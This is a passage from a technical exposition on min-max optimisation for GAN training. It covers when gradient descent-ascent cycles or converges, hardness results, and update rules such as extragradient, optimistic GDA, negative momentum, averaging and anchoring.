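Suppose each side has two options and the hidden game has a single equilibrium, which is mixed. Continuous GDA then follows a closed loop from every "safe" start, meaning one where neither player's function has a zero gradient and both functions can reach their equilibrium outputs by following their gradients up or down. With more options, the motion is recurrent, provided for example that each output is a sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, of its own separate parameter. If the players instead take simultaneous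 discrete steps, with sigmoid outputs and a safe start, the quantity that continuous GDA conserves never decreases, so they cannot reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

From an unsafe start, GDA may converge to a point that does not solve the hidden game. Suppose the players' outputs are

$$F(\theta)=\theta^3-3\theta-2.5,\qquad G(\varphi)=\varphi^3-3\varphi+1.5,$$

and the loss is $F(\theta)\,G(\varphi)$. This is the game $xy$ with cubic functions in front, and its solution is $F=G=0$. At $\theta=-1$, $F$ has a local maximum of −0.5, and at $\varphi=1$, $G$ has a local minimum of −0.5. Because $G$ is negative there, the first player wants to raise $F$, but every small change lowers it. Because $F$ is negative, the opponent wants to lower $G$, but every small change raises it.

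Both gradients are zero at this point, and the curvature pulls both players towards it, so GDA with small steps converges to it from every nearby start. The loss there is 0.25, although the value of the hidden game is 0. The first player could reduce the loss to −7.75 by jumping to $\theta=3$, but GDA's small steps do not lead there. Flokas and colleagues prove that for some such functions, the starts that lead to a wrong point form a set of positive volume, so a random start can land in it.

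The later paper *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) adds curvature to the hidden game. If the hidden game is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other, and each output depends on its own separate parameters, continuous GDA converges to a true solution from every safe start. A small penalty can supply the curvature, though it moves the solution slightly. The curvature stops the circling, but it does not help from an unsafe start, where the obstacle is in the players' own functions.

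Circling, divergence and convergence to a wrong point look different during training and respond differently to smaller steps. In the examples above, they have these signs:

| Failure | Loss | Length of combined gradient | Effect of smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | keeps oscillating | stays away from zero | the circling continues |
| Divergence | oscillates more and more widely | grows | slower growth, or convergence if the curvature pulls inwards |
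| Wrong point | levels off | falls to zero | none |

Convergence to a wrong point is the hardest of these failures to detect, because the loss levels off and the gradient goes to zero, just as they do at a true solution.

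## Can any training method be guaranteed to converge?

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) always converges if the loss curves strongly enough in the right direction for both players. Neural network losses do not meet this condition, and under weaker conditions GDA can cycle forever. A min-max problem may have no equilibrium, and even finding a point where GDA would stop can take exponentially long.

### Strongly convex and strongly concave losses

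A loss is strongly convex in $x$, with constant $\mu>0$, if it rises above each of its tangents by at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance from the point of contact. Strong concavity in $y$ is the same condition for $-f$. Let $z=(x,y)$, let $z^*=(x^*,y^*)$ be the saddle point, and let $v=(\nabla_xf,-\nabla_yf)$ be the combined gradient. The two tangent conditions at $z$ are then

$$\nabla_xf\cdot(x-x^*)\ \ge\ f(x,y)-f(x^*,y)+\tfrac\mu2\|x-x^*\|^2,$$

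$$-\nabla_yf\cdot(y-y^*)\ \ge\ f(x,y^*)-f(x,y)+\tfrac\mu2\|y-y^*\|^2.$$

Adding them cancels $f(x,y)$ and leaves the difference $f(x,y^*)-f(x^*,y)$. This is at least $\tfrac\mu2\|z-z^*\|^2$, because a player who leaves the saddle point alone loses at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance moved. Under continuous GDA, therefore,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|z-z^*\|^2=-v(z)\cdot(z-z^*)\ \le\ -\mu\|z-z^*\|^2.$$

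The distance to the saddle point shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$ from every starting point. The interaction between the players can curve the path but cannot prevent convergence. The proof relies on strong monotonicity, which means that $(v(z)-v(z'))\cdot(z-z')\ge\mu\|z-z'\|^2$ for any two points $z$ and $z'$.

With a finite step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most $1-2\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2$, where $L$ is the largest rate at which $v$ changes, so GDA converges if $\eta<2\mu/L^2$. For the game $\tfrac c2x^2+xy-\tfrac c2y^2$, this bound is $2c/(1+c^2)$, the threshold found earlier.

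### A weaker condition and a counterexample

In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent can reach the minimum of a loss that is not convex. A sufficient requirement is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which says that for some constant $C$ and every $z$,

$$g(z)-\inf g\ \le\ C\,\|\nabla g(z)\|^2.$$

The slope can then be zero only at a minimum. Under continuous gradient descent, the gap $g-\inf g$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla g\|^2$, which is at least $1/C$ times the gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially. The function $x^2+3\sin^2x$ satisfies the condition although it curves downwards in places.

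A min-max problem satisfies the two-sided PL condition if $f$ satisfies the PL condition in $x$ for every fixed $y$, and $-f$ satisfies it in $y$ for every fixed $x$, all with the same constant $C$. Any point where both gradients are zero is then a true saddle point, so these problems have none of the false solutions where GDA settled in the hidden games of the previous section.

The two-sided PL condition does not rule out cycling. *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs an infinitely smooth function on the square $[-1,1]^2$ that satisfies the condition and whose gradients are both zero only at the origin. Continuous GDA circles the origin forever on a closed loop from every starting point in some open set. A random start therefore has a positive probability of never converging, even though the game has a unique saddle point.

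Near the origin, the function is $\tfrac\gamma2x^2+xy-\tfrac\gamma2y^2$ with $\gamma\approx0.253$, so the paths spiral inward. Further out, Mourrat deforms it until the motion conserves $p^4+q^4$, where $p$ and $q$ are the coordinates after a rotation by 22.5 degrees, and the paths become loops shaped like rounded squares. The PL condition allows this because, for a smooth function of one variable on an interval, it restricts the curvature only where the slope is zero. Elsewhere the function can be concave for the minimising player or convex for the maximising player, and the inward and outward motion cancels over each loop.

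A second version of the example is strongly convex in $x$ and PL in $y$, so strong curvature for one player is not enough to guarantee convergence either. Both results are about continuous motion. Mourrat expects them to hold for discrete steps too but leaves the proof to later work.

Under the two-sided PL condition, GDA still converges from any start close enough to the saddle point, because the condition forces the curvature needed for convergence there. It also converges from further away if one player moves much faster than the other. The fast player stays near its best response, so the slow player in effect descends the single function $\Phi(x)=\max_yf(x,y)$, and descent on a single function cannot cycle.

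*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) examines how much faster the opponent has to be when the PL condition is assumed only on the opponent's side. Let $\kappa=2C\ell$, where $\ell$ bounds the rate at which the gradients of $f$ change. If the opponent's steps are larger by a factor of order $\kappa^2$, GDA finds a point where the gradient of $\Phi$ is close to zero. If the factor is of lower order, GDA fails in some games, even with exact gradients. For $\kappa=100$, the factor needed is of the order of 10,000.

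Such a large ratio makes training slow. Reducing the gradient of $\Phi$ to length $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps in the worst case, and noisy gradients add a term of order $\kappa^4/\varepsilon^4$. The target is also weaker than before, since a point where $\Phi$ is flat need not be an equilibrium or even a minimum of $\Phi$.

### Games without an equilibrium

The guarantees for strongly convex-concave and two-sided PL games are of convergence to a saddle point, and a GAN may not have one. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's example from the first section, the generator cannot reproduce the data and the game has no Nash equilibrium. They also show that GANs may lack even a local equilibrium, in which neither player gains from a small change.

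Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker target than a Nash equilibrium, the proximal equilibrium, which accounts for the order of play. The discriminator may adjust to the generator before the generator's loss is final, but with a penalty that grows with the distance it moves and with a constant $\lambda$. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains the two extremes. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the discriminator stays where it is and the definition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the discriminator responds freely, which gives the min-max solution, or Stackelberg equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which the discriminator estimates a distance between the real and generated distributions, provides a proximal equilibrium.

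Jin and colleagues define a local version of the min-max solution. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a local minimax point if $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*,y)$ and, for every small enough $\varepsilon$, $x^*$ is a local minimum of

$$g_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{\|y-y^*\|\le\varepsilon}f(x,y).$$

The first player must do well against an opponent that can make a small reply. In a local Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player assumes that the other stands still. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the reverse is false. Daskalakis and Panageas, in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, give a function that illustrates the difference:

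$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac18x^2+0.6\,xy-\tfrac12y^2.$$

If $y$ stays at 0, the first player can lower the loss by moving away from $x=0$ in either direction, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the opponent's best reply to $x$ is $y=0.6x$, which makes the loss $0.055x^2$. Moving away therefore raises the loss once the opponent responds, so the origin is a local minimax point. GDA with small steps converges to it from nearby because the eigenvalues of its dynamics, −0.2 and −0.55, are both negative.

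Local minimax points may not exist either. The game $(x-y)^2$ on $[0,1]$, the first example of a min-max problem, has none. Its min-max solution is $x=1/2$, where the opponent's best replies are 0 and 1. If the opponent is at 1 and can make only small moves, the first player gains by moving towards 1, so $x=1/2$ is not a local minimum of $g_\varepsilon$.

GDA nevertheless converges in this game. From $(0.6,0.5)$, $x$ and $y$ fall at the same speed until $y$ reaches 0, and $x$ then approaches 0 as well. At $(0,0)$ the loss and both gradients are zero, but the opponent could raise the loss to 1 by jumping to $y=1$. No choice of $x$ in the interval has a higher worst-case loss, whereas $x=1/2$ would have limited the loss to 1/4.

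### Letcher's impossibility theorem

A better update rule cannot solve the problem in every game. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves this with a two-player game in which each player controls one number. The players share an interaction term,

$$h(x,y)=xy+\frac14\left(\frac{y^4}{1+x^2}-\frac{x^4}{1+y^2}\right),$$

and their losses are

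$$L_1=\frac{x^6}{6}-\frac{x^2}{2}+h(x,y),\qquad L_2=\frac{y^6}{6}-\frac{y^2}{2}-h(x,y).$$

Both losses go to infinity as the parameters do. A single continuous loss with this property always has a minimum. This game, however, has only one critical point, meaning a point where each player's gradient in its own parameter is zero. It is the origin, and it is a strict maximum: $L_1$ has a second derivative of −1 in $x$, and $L_2$ has the same in $y$, so each player can lower its own loss by moving a little in either direction. Any algorithm must therefore do one of four things:

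1. The parameters grow without limit, and both losses become infinite.
2. The parameters converge to the strict maximum.
3. The parameters converge to a point where at least one player's gradient is not zero.
4. The parameters stay bounded but never converge.

Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at critical points and, with suitable settings, avoids strict maxima from almost every starting point. No reasonable algorithm converges in this game. In 1,000 runs with a small step size, alternating GDA cycled, and so did several methods designed to prevent cycling.

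This is not a pure min-max problem. The term $h$ is a loss to one player and a gain to the other, but each remaining term appears in only one player's loss, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ do not sum to zero. The proof would not work for a zero-sum game, where one loss must go to minus infinity whenever the other goes to plus infinity.

Letcher also gives a zero-sum game in which the only critical point is a strict maximum:

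$$f(x,y)=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{x^2}{2}+xy+\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{y^4}{4}.$$

Here the result covers only a list of existing algorithms, which almost surely stay bounded but do not converge if their steps are small enough. The min-max problem has a solution at $x=0$, which limits the worst-case loss to 1/4. But the opponent's best replies to $x=0$ are $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and each gives the first player a reason to move away from 0. An equilibrium does exist in mixed strategies. If both players choose between 1 and −1 with equal probability, the average loss is 0 and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, as in matching pennies. A training run that adjusts a single $x$ and a single $y$ cannot settle at such a mixture.

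A good critical point may be of little use if few runs can reach it. Letcher changes the first game only inside a tiny disc around the origin, making the origin a strict minimum and an attractive solution for both players. Outside the disc, the motion is unchanged. For a fixed distribution of starting points, a small enough disc makes any reasonable algorithm cycle or diverge with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

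Random gradients and shrinking steps do not remove the difficulty. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) find that a broad class of methods that use them can end up in spurious attractors with arbitrarily high probability. These are sets that draw the algorithms in but contain no stationary point. The examples have only two parameters and differ only slightly from bilinear games such as $xy$. Letcher leaves open whether large GANs have similar attractors.

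### How hard it is to find a stationary point

If the players' choices are limited to a compact convex set and $f$ is smooth, there is always a stationary point, meaning one that a GDA step followed by projection back into the set leaves unchanged. This follows from Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map of such a set into itself has a fixed point. Stationary points can be poor solutions, as $(0,0)$ was for $(x-y)^2$, but an algorithm can always find one approximately if given enough time. How much time it needs is a question of computational complexity.

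*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies the problem of finding a point where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. If $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ bounds the rate at which the gradient changes, such a point always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete. If the players can move any distance, such a point may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

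PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem involves a finite set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. The arrows therefore form lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another end of a line, which must exist because the given line must end. Each point has an $n$-bit name, and a short program computes the neighbours of any point, but following the line can take nearly $2^n$ steps.

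A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient (polynomial-time) method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on this unsolved question. If an algorithm can access $f$ only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, the number of queries it needs in the worst case is exponential in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, the dimension, and the bounds on the gradient and its rate of change. The analogous task in minimisation needs only polynomially many queries.

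The difference arises because min-max problems lack a progress measure, as described in the previous section. In minimisation, each improving move lowers the loss, so the loss at a point shows how far along the path it is. In a min-max problem, the same few values can recur all along a very long path, so examining one stretch gives an algorithm almost no information about where the path ends.

### From coupled to separate constraints

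The 2020 hardness proof did not cover GANs or adversarial training, because it used coupled constraints, in which the values one player can choose depend on the other's choice. In GANs and adversarial training, $x$ and $y$ range over separate sets. A GAN's generator does not restrict the discriminator's weights, and a classifier does not restrict the attacker's perturbations.

Coupled constraints alone can make a min-max problem hard. Bilinear problems are easy when the players' constraints are separate, but *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that they become PPAD-hard when the two players have different coupled constraints.

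*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) closed the gap by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when every parameter ranges independently between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs used coupled constraints to keep $x$ close to $y$. The players' incentives cannot easily replace those constraints, because if one player gains from staying close, the other gains from moving away. The new proof builds a game out of two hard problems. At any stationary point, $x$ and $y$ are either far apart everywhere a logical circuit requires it, which solves the first problem, or too close in at least one of those places, which solves the second.

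In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, added the matching query bound. With separate constraints, $d$ parameters per player and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the known costs are now:

| Problem | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | approximate global solution | polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
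| Non-convex minimisation, no opponent | approximate stationary point | at most order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Non-convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | approximate local solution | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Non-convex in $x$, non-concave in $y$ | approximate stationary point | exponential in $d$ in the worst case |

The last row holds even if $1/\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially with $d$, and even if the algorithm may do unlimited computation between queries.

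Problems of this kind can be hard even when their formulas are simple. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. Problems with few parameters can also be hard if the required precision is high. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when each player controls a single number, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries. Even with a complete description of $f$, the problem is hard for CLS, a class within PPAD that also contains the search for stationary points in ordinary minimisation. However, a grid search over the two numbers still finds a rough answer quickly.

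These are all worst-case results about specially constructed objectives. They rule out an efficient method that works for every smooth min-max problem, but a particular GAN may be much easier to train.

### A loop of equilibria

In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (November 2026), Soleymani, Farina and colleagues identify an obstacle to guaranteed convergence that remains even with unlimited computing power. They consider update rules that are continuous, meaning that nearby points move to nearby points, and that leave every stationary point where it is. They ask whether such a rule can bring all starting points close to the set of stationary points within the same fixed number of steps.

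In their example, each player chooses a point in a three-dimensional cube. With the signs arranged so that the first player minimises, the loss is

$$f(x,y)=-\phi(x)-\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2,\qquad \phi(x)=x_1x_2-x_1x_3+x_2x_3-x_2.$$

The opponent does best by copying $x$, so $x=y$ at every stationary point. There, $x$ can only be at the centre of the cube or on a closed loop of six of its edges. If a film were stretched across this loop inside the cube, the rule would have to leave the film's edge in place and move the rest close to the loop. A continuous rule cannot do this, because the film would have to tear.

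The theorem covers GDA, and methods with momentum or a limited memory of past steps if they meet the same conditions. It still holds if the game changes slightly or if approximate stationary points are acceptable. It does not cover random or discontinuous rules, or methods that aim for one chosen equilibrium.

This is a weaker barrier than cycling. Because the opponent can copy $x$ exactly, the min-max problem reduces to maximising $\phi$ over the cube, and Soleymani and colleagues note that the barrier applies even to plain gradient ascent on $\phi$. Gradient ascent with small steps still reaches a stationary point from each start, but no single time limit holds for all starts, since runs that begin very near the centre can take arbitrarily long to leave. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of proof, based on a continuous quantity that is zero at every stationary point and falls everywhere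 else, but individual runs may still converge.

### Neural networks that provably converge

A guarantee for neural networks has to use some special structure. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, find enough of it in certain games between wide two-layer networks. If $F$ and $G$ are the outputs of the two players' networks on their training inputs, the loss has the form

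$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex and $I_2$ is bilinear. The game is therefore strongly convex-concave in the outputs, although it is neither convex nor concave in the weights.

The proof has two main steps. First, if a network is wide enough and its initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, small changes to the weights can move its outputs in every direction. The good curvature in the outputs then gives a two-sided PL condition in the weights. Second, alternating GDA moves the weights only a short total distance, so they stay in the region where this condition holds. The proof of this bound uses a weighted combination of how much each player could still improve. With high probability, the networks come within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

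These conditions are far from those used in practice. The width must grow roughly as $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, while comparable results for minimisation need it to grow only as $n$. For the 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, this is about 280 billion hidden units, before constant factors. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions and covers only two-layer networks.

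The theorem also restricts the form of the loss. Each network takes its own fixed inputs, and the two networks' outputs interact only through the bilinear term. The original GAN objective does not have this form because the discriminator takes the generator's output as its input. Making the networks wider would not make the theorem apply.

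## Which changes to the update rule stop the oscillation?

Several small changes to gradient descent-ascent (GDA) turn its outward spiral in the game $f(x,y)=xy$ into an inward one. Most of them let each player react to where the opponent is heading. Nearly all the convergence proofs assume a loss that is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and neural network losses don't satisfy this assumption.

As before, $z=(x,y)$ and $v=(\nabla_xf,-\nabla_yf)$, so a simultaneous GDA step is $z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta v(z_t)$. Each test run below uses $f(x,y)=xy$, starts at $(1,0)$ and takes 100 steps, with $\eta=0.1$ unless stated otherwise. Simultaneous GDA ends 1.64 from the equilibrium, and alternating GDA ends 1.02 from it.

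### Stepping with the next gradient

GDA diverges on $xy$ because each step follows the tangent at its starting point and so lands outside the circle. The proximal point method uses the gradient at the end of the step instead:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,v(z_{t+1}).$$

Now the old point lies on the tangent through the new one, so the new point is on a smaller circle. Each step divides the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, the factor by which GDA multiplies it, and the test run ends at $1/1.64\approx0.61$. The method converges on $xy$ for any step size. But $z_{t+1}$ appears on both sides of the update, so every step requires solving an equation, which usually takes too much computation for a neural network.

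Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, replaces the unknown next point with a guess. It takes a trial GDA step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move from the original point:

$$z_{t+1/2}=z_t-\eta\,v(z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,v(z_{t+1/2}).$$

From $(1,0)$, the trial step leads to $(1,0.1)$. Because $y$ is positive there, the gradient at that point lowers $x$ to 0.99 at once, whereas GDA would leave it at 1 for another step. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 whenever $\eta<1$. The test run ends at a distance of 0.61, but it computes 200 gradients. With 100, it would only have reached 0.78.

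Optimistic GDA avoids the extra gradient by reusing the previous one:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-2\eta\,v(z_t)+\eta\,v(z_{t-1}).$$

The combination $2v(z_t)-v(z_{t-1})$ is a forecast of the next gradient, assuming the gradient changes by as much as it did last time. If the first step is a plain GDA step, the test run again ends at 0.61, but now requires one new gradient per step.

The three results agree because extragradient and optimistic GDA both approximate the proximal point method. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) proves that one step of either method differs from a proximal step by less than order $\eta^2$. The paper uses this to show that both methods converge linearly on bilinear games with a square, invertible matrix and on strongly convex-concave problems. Linear convergence means that, in the long run, the error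 shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. For bilinear games, $\kappa$ is the squared ratio of the largest interaction strength to the smallest, so strengths of 10 and 1 give $\kappa=100$.

The game $xy$ is also a very simple GAN. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the data follow a normal distribution with unknown mean $a$, the generator shifts its noise by $\theta$, and the discriminator is linear with weights $w$. The Wasserstein GAN loss is then $w\cdot(a-\theta)$, which is $xy$ in shifted coordinates. With $a=(3,4)$ and gradient training, $\theta$ circled $a$. Momentum, extra discriminator steps and a gradient penalty on the discriminator narrowed the cycle but did not remove it. With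 optimistic training, $\theta$ converged to $a$.

### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a multiple $\beta$ of the last displacement to each step. A positive $\beta$ speeds up ordinary minimisation but cannot make GDA converge on $xy$. A negative $\beta$ can, provided that the players alternate. The first player's update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\beta(x_t-x_{t-1})-\eta\nabla_xf(x_t,y_t),$$

and the opponent then takes the matching step up $f$, with its own momentum term and a gradient that uses the new $x_{t+1}$.

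With $\beta=-1/2$, the test run ends at about 0.87. Progress is slower partly because each step undoes half of the previous one.

Beyond bilinear and quadratic games, earlier global convergence proofs for negative momentum covered only strongly convex-concave problems. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) extends them to all smooth convex-concave problems that have a solution, using momentum $\beta=-1/2$ and step size $\eta=1/(5L)$, where $L$ bounds the rate at which the gradient changes. The squared length of the gradient, averaged over $T$ steps, falls at least as fast as $1/T$. In a long run, a randomly chosen point therefore has a small squared gradient on average, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the last point.

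### Averaging and regret

Another approach keeps the update rule but returns the average of all the iterates. If the iterates circle the equilibrium, their average approaches it while the last iterate keeps moving. On $xy$ this works for alternating GDA, whose average is 0.19 from the equilibrium after 100 steps and 0.005 after 1,000. It fails for simultaneous GDA because the orbit grows too fast for averaging to cancel it. The average is 0.26 from the equilibrium after 100 steps and 1.44 after 1,000, and Gidel and colleagues prove that it diverges.

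The general justification comes from regret, which compares a player's average result with that of the best fixed choice. Let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be the two players' regrets after $T$ steps, $\bar f$ the average loss along the run, and $(\bar x,\bar y)$ the average iterate. If $f$ is convex in $x$, then for every $y$

$$f(\bar x,y)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_t f(x_t,y)\ \le\ \bar f+r_y.$$

The first inequality is Jensen's inequality, and the second is the definition of the opponent's regret. If $f$ is concave in $y$, the same argument for the other player gives $f(x,\bar y)\ge\bar f-r_x$ for every $x$. Together,

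$$\max_yf(\bar x,y)-\min_xf(x,\bar y)\ \le\ r_x+r_y.$$

The left-hand side is the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by deviating from the average. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so if both players have low regret, the average is close to equilibrium. On bounded convex sets, GDA with a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ reduces the gap to order $1/\sqrt T$. The bounds matter because simultaneous GDA has no such guarantee on the unbounded game $xy$.

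The first step of the argument fails for neural networks. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) points out that Jensen's inequality no longer applies, so low regret guarantees nothing about the averaged weights. For example, suppose a two-layer linear network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both return the input unchanged, but their average, $(0,0)$, always returns zero. Averaging the outputs of the two networks instead would still return the input.

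Averaging weights can still work in practice. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR10 and measured the inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety where higher is better. Uniform averaging raised the score from 7.90 to 8.47 for a GAN trained with extragradient steps and the Adam optimiser, but lowered it from 6.05 to 5.85 for one trained with ordinary simultaneous Adam steps.

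### Anchoring

Anchored GDA adds a pull towards the starting point:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha_t\,v(z_t)+\beta_t\,(z_0-z_t).$$

Like curvature, the pull turns the circles into inward spirals, but it also moves the point where the players settle. On $xy$ with constant $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, they settle 0.10 from the equilibrium. The pull therefore has to fade during training, but slowly enough that the rotation stops first.

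Earlier work had proved that the squared length of the gradient at the last iterate falls as $1/t^{2-2p}$ for any $p$ strictly between 1/2 and 1. This comes arbitrarily close to $1/t$ without reaching it, and whether anchored GDA could achieve $1/t$ itself remained open. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, proved that it can, for every smooth convex-concave problem with a saddle point. Their schedule is

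$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{K\sqrt{t+\gamma}},\qquad \beta_t=\frac{\gamma}{t+\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge2,$$

where $K$ bounds the rate at which $v$ changes. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof autonomously and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that the iterates stay within a bounded distance of the solution and that consecutive iterates differ by at most order $1/t$. Rearranging the update rule then bounds the gradient.

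On $xy$ with $\gamma=2$, the pull and the rotation balance at a distance of roughly $2/\sqrt t$ from the equilibrium, so the squared gradient falls like $4/t$ and this schedule cannot beat the theorem's rate. The distance is about 0.20 after 100 steps, over which the step size shrinks from 0.71 to 0.10, and about 0.06 after 1,000. Extragradient with a constant step of 0.1 is farther away at 100 steps but reaches 0.007 by 1,000. Anchored GDA needs only one gradient per step, and Surina and colleagues value it mainly for its stability when gradients are noisy, although their theorem assumes exact gradients.

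### Changing the direction with second derivatives

Three other methods use second derivatives to add an inward component to the GDA direction. Consensus optimisation makes both players also reduce the length of the combined gradient:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,(v+\gamma J^\top v).$$

Here $J$ is the derivative matrix of $v$, and $J^\top v$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|v\|^2$. On $xy$ this extra term is $(x,y)$, which points directly away from the equilibrium, so stepping against it moves the players toward the equilibrium. With $\gamma=1$ the test run ends at 0.00005. With $\gamma=0.1$ it matches extragradient exactly, because on this game extragradient is the same method with $\gamma=\eta$. Extragradient computes the correction from gradients at two nearby points, so it does not need second derivatives.

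Symplectic gradient adjustment, which Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues developed from their decomposition of $J$ into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$, keeps only the part of the correction that comes from the interaction:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,(v+\lambda A^\top v).$$

On $xy$, where the symmetric part $S$ of the Jacobian is zero, symplectic gradient adjustment coincides with consensus optimisation. In a problem with no interaction between the players, it reduces to plain GDA, while consensus optimisation still adds its penalty on the gradient norm.

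Competitive gradient descent lets each player plan for the other's simultaneous step. At each point it replaces the game with a local one that has a linear term for each player, a bilinear interaction and a penalty on long steps, and it moves to the equilibrium of that local game. For the first player, this gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(I+\eta^2f_{xy}f_{yx})^{-1}\big(\nabla_xf+\eta f_{xy}\nabla_yf\big),$$

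and the opponent's update is the mirror image. On $xy$ it is identical to the proximal point method and ends at 0.61.

Using second derivatives adds computation to each step. A network with a million weights has a second-derivative matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store. Consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment need only the product of this matrix with one vector, which a second pass of backpropagation can compute. Competitive gradient descent also has to solve a system of linear equations at every step, which usually takes several such products.

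A more serious problem is that $\|v\|$ is zero at every critical point, including bad ones. In the game $\tfrac c2x^2+xy-\tfrac c2y^2$ with $c=-0.5$, each player could do better by moving away from the origin in either direction. GDA leaves the origin, but consensus optimisation with $\gamma=1$ and symplectic gradient adjustment with $\lambda=1$ converge to it. Balduzzi and colleagues address this by choosing the sign of $\lambda$ at each step according to whether the adjustment appears to point towards a stable or an unstable critical point. Extragradient has a weaker form of the same fault, since with $\eta=0.1$ it converges to the origin when $c=-0.02$. Suppressing rotation can therefore make a training run look more stable without improving its result.

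### Separate learning rates

GAN training often uses different learning rates for the generator and the discriminator. If $x$ moves with step size $\alpha$ and $y$ with step size $\beta$, the eigenvalues of the update on $xy$ are $1\pm i\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$. Their squared magnitude is $1+\alpha\beta$, so the players still diverge, but unequal rates make their path an elliptical rather than circular spiral.

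They help when one player has curvature that the other lacks. For example, in the game

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2,$$

the opponent's best reply is $y=2x$, which makes the loss $x^2$, so the min-max solution is $x=0$. At equal speeds, continuous GDA spirals away from it, because the first player can lower the loss by moving before the opponent has responded. If the opponent moves $\tau$ times as fast, the derivative matrix of the motion has determinant $2\tau$ and trace $2-\tau$, so GDA converges exactly when $\tau>2$. As under the two-sided PL condition, the first player then in effect descends the worst-case loss.

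*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) cites an influential result on two-timescale GDA for losses $f$ that are concave in $y$ but may be non-convex in $x$. The method converges if $f$ is smooth, its slope in $x$ is bounded and $y$ ranges over a compact set, but only in a weaker sense than reaching a saddle point.

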